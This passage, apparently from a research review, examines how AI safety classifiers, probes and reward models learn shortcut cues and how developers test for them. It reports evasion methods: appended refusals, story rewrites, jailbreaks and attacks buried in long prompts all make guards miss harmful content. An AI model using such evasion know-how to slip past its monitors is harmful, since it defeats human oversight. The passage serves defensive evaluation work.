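Recent guards do much better. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained LR-Guard to weigh a harmless and a harmful interpretation of each prompt internally before giving a verdict. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, they compared it with ARBITER, an earlier guard that writes out both interpretations, and with two versions of Llama Guard.

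| Guard | Unsafe prompts caught (of 200) | Safe prompts flagged (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| LR-Guard | 191 (95.5%) | 10 (4.0%) |
| ARBITER | 194 (97.0%) | 12 (4.8%) |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 160 (80.0%) | 8 (3.2%) |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 155 (77.5%) | 17 (6.8%) |

For the two Llama Guards, the numbers of flagged safe prompts are calculated from the published precision and recall. Llama Guard 3 flagged the fewest safe prompts but missed 40 unsafe ones. Testing it only on safe prompts would have hidden those misses, so the unsafe counterparts are needed too.

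Even so, these totals don't show how often a word misled a guard. If LR-Guard flagged both a safe prompt and its unsafe counterpart, it may have responded to the word they share. If it flagged only the safe prompt, something other than that word must explain the error. Counting the pairs with each outcome would distinguish these cases, which can't be done from the two separate rates usually reported.

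A good score on XSTest also applies only to single English questions, the one kind of prompt in the test. XSTest can expose a bad classifier, as it did with the probes of Wang and colleagues. But a good score is weaker evidence, because the prompts have been public since 2023 and developers can train on them or on close variants.

### Training on harmful and harmless pairs

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from Astroware AI, describes an attempt to prevent this kind of shortcut by training on pairs. The developers wrote a policy with 2,940 subcategories of harmful and harmless requests. For each harmful subcategory, they wrote a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible but changes the purpose. For example, a request for help with arson might be paired with a question about how investigators recognise arson. A language model then generated prompts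 from these descriptions. The pool of generated data includes 155,769 harmless counterparts, and the final dataset has about 1.26 million prompts.

Each harmless counterpart approaches its topic from one of nine angles, such as law, history, journalism or medicine. This could create a new shortcut, since a guard might learn that any request with a journalistic tone is harmless. The developers tried to prevent this by adding disguises, such as role-play and claims of educational purpose, to both harmful and harmless prompts. They also kept each prompt, its counterpart and all their variants together when they divided the data, so the test set did not contain near-copies of training prompts.

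The smaller HaloGuard, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best other open guard tested. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. But *HaloGuard 1.0* contains no experiment that isolates the effect of the pairs. The guard also had a very large training set, a detailed policy, many ordinary harmless prompts and disguised attacks, any of which could explain the improvement. A fair test would replace the harmless counterparts with the same number of unrelated harmless prompts, retrain the guard and compare the two versions.

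The seven benchmarks do not include XSTest, an obvious choice for that comparison. However, XSTest would no longer be a clean test of HaloGuard, because the developers modeled their training data on prompts derived from it. New pairs written by people who had not seen the training data would be more informative.

In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, so the translations had no harmless pairs. The guard learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of harm and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. In response, the developers translated the harmless counterparts too.

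This helped only partly. The final 0.8-billion-parameter guard wrongly flagged 22.5% of harmless prompts in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, close to the 22.1% for English in this comparison. It wrongly flagged 68.5% in Indian languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. The larger guard, with 4 billion parameters, reduced these rates only to 60.7% and 52.6%. The developers attribute the high rates to a shortage of good training examples in those languages. The similar rates for English and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean suggest that unfamiliar scripts don't fully explain the errors.

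### Cues that nobody tests

A counterfactual test can detect only the shortcuts that its designers thought to test for. An English test such as XSTest could not have revealed that HaloGuard treated Chinese writing as dangerous, however many prompts it contained. Similarly, the low flip rates of the Nemotron guards cover only added refusals, and do not show whether a formal tone, a false citation or an unusual layout would mislead the guards.

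Even for a known cue, the flip rate depends on which versions the developer tries. When Feng and colleagues tried one refusal, the smaller GuardReasoner changed its verdict on 10.0% of the harmful responses. The rate rose to 21.7% with three refusals and 28.1% with six, with no sign of levelling off. WildGuard's rate barely rose after the second refusal. A flip rate is therefore a minimum estimate of the cue's effect, and a low one may only mean that the developer chose ineffective examples.

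The refusal shortcut was also unusually easy to suspect. WildGuardMix and GR-Train record both whether a response is harmful and whether it is a refusal, so a count showed that almost no responses were labeled as both. Most datasets have no labels for tone, sentence structure or the source of a message, so developers can't use the same method to find shortcuts based on those features.

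## Attribution clustering and counterfactual tests compared

Counterfactual tests depend on someone suspecting the right cue, while attribution clustering depends on someone recognising the cue in a cluster. Two user studies give some idea of how well people do these tasks, though neither used a safety classifier.

### What people find with each tool

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, each linked to one class. The researchers then added the shortcut to images that a classifier had put in other classes. They counted a classifier as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of these images moved to the linked class, and as clean if fewer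 than 10% did.

They then scored how similar each heatmap was to an ideal map that highlights only the cue, with 1 meaning identical and close to 0 meaning unrelated. On hand X-rays with the tag, heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the classifier that relied on it, depending on the attribution method, and 0.46 to 0.61 for the clean classifier. On dogs, the plain gradient scored higher for the clean classifier (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). Some of this similarity may come from empty areas that the maps share, but a developer could still easily have concluded that the clean classifier used the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

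In the second part of the study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some saw heatmaps, some saw the training images that most influenced the prediction, and others saw concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on predefined concepts. A control condition showed only the predictions. The researchers warned only one randomly chosen group of participants about possible shortcuts.

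| Median rating | Clean classifier, no warning | Clean classifier, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Unwarned participants did not reject the classifier with the shortcut, whichever explanation they saw. Heatmaps and concept scores raised some doubt, but only lowered their median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Participants rejected the classifier only when they received both a warning and concept scores. A warning without any explanation did not help.

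These participants did not use clustering, which would have grouped similar heatmaps together and might have made the cue easier to notice. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is also more optimistic about explanations. It argues that some may reveal shortcuts nobody suspects, and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation in such cases. However, a score can register a difference that a person would overlook.

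*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied people who wrote tests instead of reading explanations. Its method, CheckList, gives testers a list of things a text classifier should handle, such as negation, names, spelling mistakes and fairness. For each one, testers can write simple examples with known answers, or make edits that should either leave the verdict unchanged or move it in a known direction.

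Eighteen people with experience in language processing spent two hours testing a BERT classifier that predicted whether two questions meant the same thing. They wrote only simple examples with known answers. The first group had no guidance, the second had the list, and the third had both the list and templates for generating many examples at once.

| Average per person | No guidance | List | List and templates |
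|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Items on the list covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list alone accounted for most of the increase in bugs found, and it takes almost no effort to provide. With only six people in each group, the exact numbers are uncertain. The participants also rated the severity of their own bugs, although a person who had written none of the tests gave nearly identical ratings overall.

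The method also helped a team of experts at Microsoft, who had already tested their commercial sentiment classifier extensively and fixed bugs reported by customers. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it had not known about.

Some of the bugs in these studies were clearly shortcuts, though not all were. A BERT classifier with 92.7% accuracy on film reviews always rated simple statements such as "I am a black woman" as negative when they contained "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and as positive when they contained "Asian" or "straight". A tester working from a list that includes fairness will know to look for this kind of shortcut, but not for one based on a copyright notice or an automatic redirect message.

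### Language models that propose the cues

Recent methods use language models to generate possible cues. Much of this work concerns reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Like safety classifiers, they learn from labelled text and can learn shortcuts.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) show a language model several answers with their rewards and ask what the high-scoring answers have in common. Other language models rewrite answers to add or remove each proposed feature while changing as little else as possible. The method measures the average change in reward, and a separate language model judges which version is better. It keeps the features that raise the reward but make answers worse according to the judge, generates variations on them and repeats the process.

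The researchers applied this method to Skywork-V2-8B, then the top model on a leading reward-model benchmark, using prompts on 20 topics. They selected 17 candidate biases, and 10 held up on new prompts. The model often gives higher scores to answers with three spaces between words, a cue that a developer would have been unlikely to put on a list to test. The search found it by starting from a typo in one of the sampled answers. It moved from spelling mistakes, which lowered the score, to repeated words, which lowered it further, and then to extra spacing, which raised it.

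Some preferences also depended on the topic. The reward model strongly favoured lists in answers to how-to questions but not in a broad mixture of prompts. A safety classifier might similarly use a cue only in messages about medicine, and a test on general messages could miss it.

Ravuru and Srivastava use a language model to write each suspected cue as a short program. For online comments, they started with 1,695 candidates. They merged duplicates and discarded faulty programs, which left 223, then used statistical tests and ranking to reduce these to ten. A run on their two-sentence task cost less than $10 in language-model fees.

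A set of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of any pattern in the comments. Rewriting comments without them lowered BERT's estimated probability of toxicity by 67 percentage points. Insults are real evidence of abuse, but the rewritten comments should still have been toxic, so BERT may have relied too heavily on these words.

Other methods vary in how much data they need. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six suspected biases from 50 pairs of answers after counterfactual filtering. *Biases in the Blind Spot* tests each proposed cue on progressively larger samples and can stop early on unpromising cues to save money. *Classifier-to-Bias* (2025) works on image classifiers and needs only the classifier and a description of its task, so a developer without labelled data could use the same idea. However, a language model that sees only a description will probably propose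 cues people already know about.

A language model given the data can find other cues, but only if they recur in the examples it is given. Ravuru and Srivastava gave their model 40 texts at a time. A cue present in 1% of texts would occur at least twice in only about 6% of such batches. Attribution clustering could help, because a cue that is rare in the data may be common within one cluster. A developer could give the language model the messages from each cluster and ask what the messages have in common, much as Bolaños and colleagues did with descriptions of sounds.

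### Strengths and blind spots

| | Attribution clustering | Leaving out datasets | Counterfactual test | Cues proposed by a language model, then tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | Good, if the attribution method suits the classifier | Only if the word's link with the label differs between datasets | Good | Good |
| Format or data source | Can find repeated text, such as redirect notices | Most suitable | Good, if the format can change on its own | Good, if the model sees the formatting |
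| Order and length | Poor with word vectors | Same limit as for single words | Good for order; harder for length, because content often changes too | Good, if the cue is written as a program |
| Meaning, such as tone | Possible with internal features, but little tested | Same limit as for single words | Possible, but rewrites may change other things | Possible with descriptions in words; difficult with short programs |
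| Access needed | Usually the classifier's weights, and many inputs | Several labelled datasets and the means to retrain | Verdicts only | Verdicts or scores, and a language model |
| Human labour | Choosing settings and interpreting groups | Collecting datasets and investigating drops | Thinking of cues and checking edited labels | Reviewing proposals and checking edited labels |
| Meaning of a negative result | Very little; a shortcut may be rare, universal or invisible to the method | No sign of reliance on cues specific to one dataset; shared shortcuts can remain | The tested wording has at most a small effect on this kind of message | None of the proposed cues had a detectable effect |

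The last row is the main argument for counterfactual tests. If a counterfactual test finds nothing, the developer can calculate how large an effect it could have missed, which isn't possible when clustering finds nothing.

### How many examples are enough

The chance of seeing a cue at least once in *n* random inputs, when it occurs in a share *p* of them, is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

A random sample needs 299 examples to have a 95% chance of including a cue that appears in 1% of inputs, and 2,995 for a cue that appears in 0.1%. But someone who reads 299 messages will see the 1% cue only about three times, scattered among messages with nothing unusual in common, and may well not notice it.

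Among 10,000 inputs, the same cue appears about 100 times, so there are about 100 maps to cluster. They may not all end up in one group. In the film-review experiment, the best vectors grouped about half of the reviews with ratings, which would mean a group of about 50 maps here. In most of Delzer and Bender's experiments, the rarest groups also made up 1% of the images, and SpRAy's labels were unusable in four of nine settings. If a cue appeared in 0.1% of inputs, there would be only about ten maps to cluster.

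A counterfactual test doesn't have this problem, because the developer can insert a rare cue into as many messages as necessary. If none of *n* verdicts change, the highest true flip rate *u* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-u)^n = 0.05$$

If none of *n* responses flip, the true flip rate could still be as high as roughly 3 divided by *n*. The main refusal test used 282 harmful responses, so even if none had flipped, the true rate could have been about 1%. At that rate, a service that received 100,000 similar responses might let about 1,000 through because of the cue. With only 20 responses and no flips, the true rate could be as high as 14%.

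Small samples can also make a test inconclusive. Ravuru and Srivastava had only 27 usable pairs for the rare combination of "always" or "every" with "never" or "no", which gave them a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. About 80 pairs would have raised that chance to 80%. Their conclusion that neither classifier used the cue may be right, but the test provides little evidence for it.

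Testing many cues raises the risk that some will appear to have an effect by chance. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy therefore corrected for the number of cues tested and repeated the tests on new prompts.

### An audit before release

The methods can be combined so that each makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. In this invented example, a company trains a guard on 40,000 messages, half of them harmful, from eight sources. One source is a contractor whose attacks often ask for the answer in numbered steps. Such requests, in many wordings, appear in 1,140 harmful messages and only 60 harmless ones. People also ask for numbered steps to bake bread or assemble a bookshelf, so the guard should not treat the request as a sign of harm.

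**1. Audit label associations.** The company counts which words and formats occur mostly with one label. "Numbered" and "steps" rank far below "malware" and "explosive" because each wording is fairly rare. The company can also train a small model on a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to decide the label. Jaimes (2025) did this for the two-sentence task in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*. A classifier given only the second sentence was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. There is good evidence that this step finds cues in datasets, but the step doesn't show which cues a classifier uses.

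**2. Holding out whole datasets.** The guard catches 96% of similar attacks when the contractor's messages are in its training data and 70% when they are not. Fomin's results for probes show that such drops are common and that ordinary cross-validation hides them. The company now knows that performance depends on this source, but the drop may have occurred because the contractor's attacks are of a new kind, rather than because the guard learned a shortcut.

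**3. Cluster attributions.** The company computes attributions for 10,000 messages that it kept out of training. About 300 of them ask for numbered steps, and 150 of these form a group with high scores on "steps", "numbered" and "list". The group includes a harmless question about a bookshelf, which makes an employee suspicious. This step has the least evidence. It has worked for planted words and film ratings in BERT, but apparently nobody has published a demonstration on a current guard, so the company should first check its attribution method with a planted token.

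**4. The company turns each suspicious cluster into a counterfactual test.** It takes 300 harmless how-to questions that the guard allows and adds a request for numbered steps. The guard then flags 42 of them (14%). When the company adds "Please answer in plain English" instead, the guard flags 6 (2%). The difference shows that the request for steps causes false alarms. The company also removes the request from harmful messages to see whether the guard starts to miss them. The evidence for this step is strong, since the same design exposed the refusal shortcut in several guards. If the cluster had not reflected a real shortcut, this test would probably have shown that with little effort.

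**5. Repair.** The company adds harmless messages that ask for numbered steps, in many wordings, and retrains the guard. Repairs often work, but their side effects vary. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's last layer on balanced groups of comments, accuracy in the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. They also used these groups in another repair method and compared the result with groups based on simple word statistics. For all eight identities, the repaired classifier wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more toxic ones, which can leave people more exposed to abuse.

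*RewardExplainer* describes training reward models on data built from the biases it had found, which improved three models on two bias benchmarks and largely preserved their general performance. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that a simple linear correction to a reward model's internal activations could reduce some biases without lowering the model's quality, but that other biases resisted it. Developers therefore can't assume that a repair will work just because they have identified the shortcut.

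**6. Retesting on fresh data.** People who have not seen the training data write 300 new questions and new ways of asking for numbered steps. Reusing the old edits would partly measure whether the guard had learned those wordings. The company also measures missed attacks and false alarms on ordinary messages, and repeats the clustering, because a guard that can no longer use one shortcut may rely more on another.

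Ravuru and Srivastava come closest to testing the whole sequence. They went from dataset patterns to counterfactual tests and repair, but did not cluster attributions. A company with little time should probably do the first, second and fourth steps before the third, clustering. If it can already compute attributions, clustering them is worth trying because it might reveal a cue that nobody had listed.

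### What developers report testing

OpenAI researchers Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that reward models can pick up labelling artefacts. They train a system to turn a reward model into a readable rubric. A rubric could expose an unwanted criterion, but it only approximates the model and might leave out a rare one.

Kramár and colleagues trained the Gemini probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the results informed the probes Google deployed. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The ordinary harmless prompts for training came from one Google service and those for testing from another. The researchers also chose the threshold on validation data that differed from the test data. For example, the ordinary harmless prompts were all unrelated to coding in validation and all about coding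 in the test.

The table compares a simple linear probe with the design the researchers selected for further experiments. It lists each one's false positive rate on harmless prompts and the share of attacks it missed.

| Test set | Similar prompts in training? | Linear probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary short prompts | Yes | 1.05% | 0.7% |
| Harmless: security questions that resemble attacks | Yes | 11.41% | 6.71% |
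| Harmless: security conversations over several turns | Yes | 8.20% | 11.48% |
| Harmless: very long coding prompts | No | 0.5% | 1.23% |
| Attacks: short requests | Yes | 13.69% | 8.58% |
| Attacks: conversations that gradually turn malicious | Yes | 63.32% | 26.25% |
| Attacks: requests in very long prompts | No | 99.13% | 3.03% |
| Attacks: short requests with known jailbreaks | No | 70.48% | 2.41% |
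| Attacks: short requests rewritten as stories | No | 47.56% | 42.46% |

The largest failure, which may not have been a shortcut, occurred because the linear probe averages its score over all tokens. Prompts can be up to a million tokens long, so a short attack has almost no effect on the average. The selected probe largely solves this problem by averaging over windows of ten tokens and using the highest result. Without a separate test on long prompts, the developers could have released a probe that missed nearly every short attack in a long prompt.

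Two other rows resemble counterfactual tests because the researchers disguised the short attack requests. Rewriting them as stories raised the selected probe's miss rate from 8.58% to 42.46%. A language model checked that the rewritten prompts still produced harmful answers, so most of the increase probably didn't come from prompts that had become harmless. The probe may depend on the direct wording of ordinary attack requests.

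Known jailbreaks had the opposite effect, lowering the miss rate from 8.58% to 2.41%. The probe may recognise attacks well despite the disguise, or it may react to the strange text that many jailbreaks add. Applying the same jailbreaks to harmless prompts would help distinguish these explanations. If the probe flagged many of those prompts too, it would be reacting to the added text.

The false positive rates are similarly ambiguous. The selected probe flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts, which could be due to alarming vocabulary or to the difficulty of the questions. Testing pairs of prompts that differ only in a suspected word would help separate the two explanations. Some of the differences are also uncertain. The published rates for harmless security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set contained only 61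 conversations. The selected probe's 11.48% would then correspond to seven false positives, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 22%.

These tests cover changes that the developers anticipated, such as longer prompts, more turns and disguised requests. The main results do not include attribution or any other search for unsuspected cues. Such a search could start with the attacks that the selected probe missed after they were rewritten as stories, since there are many of them and the developers have the original version of each.
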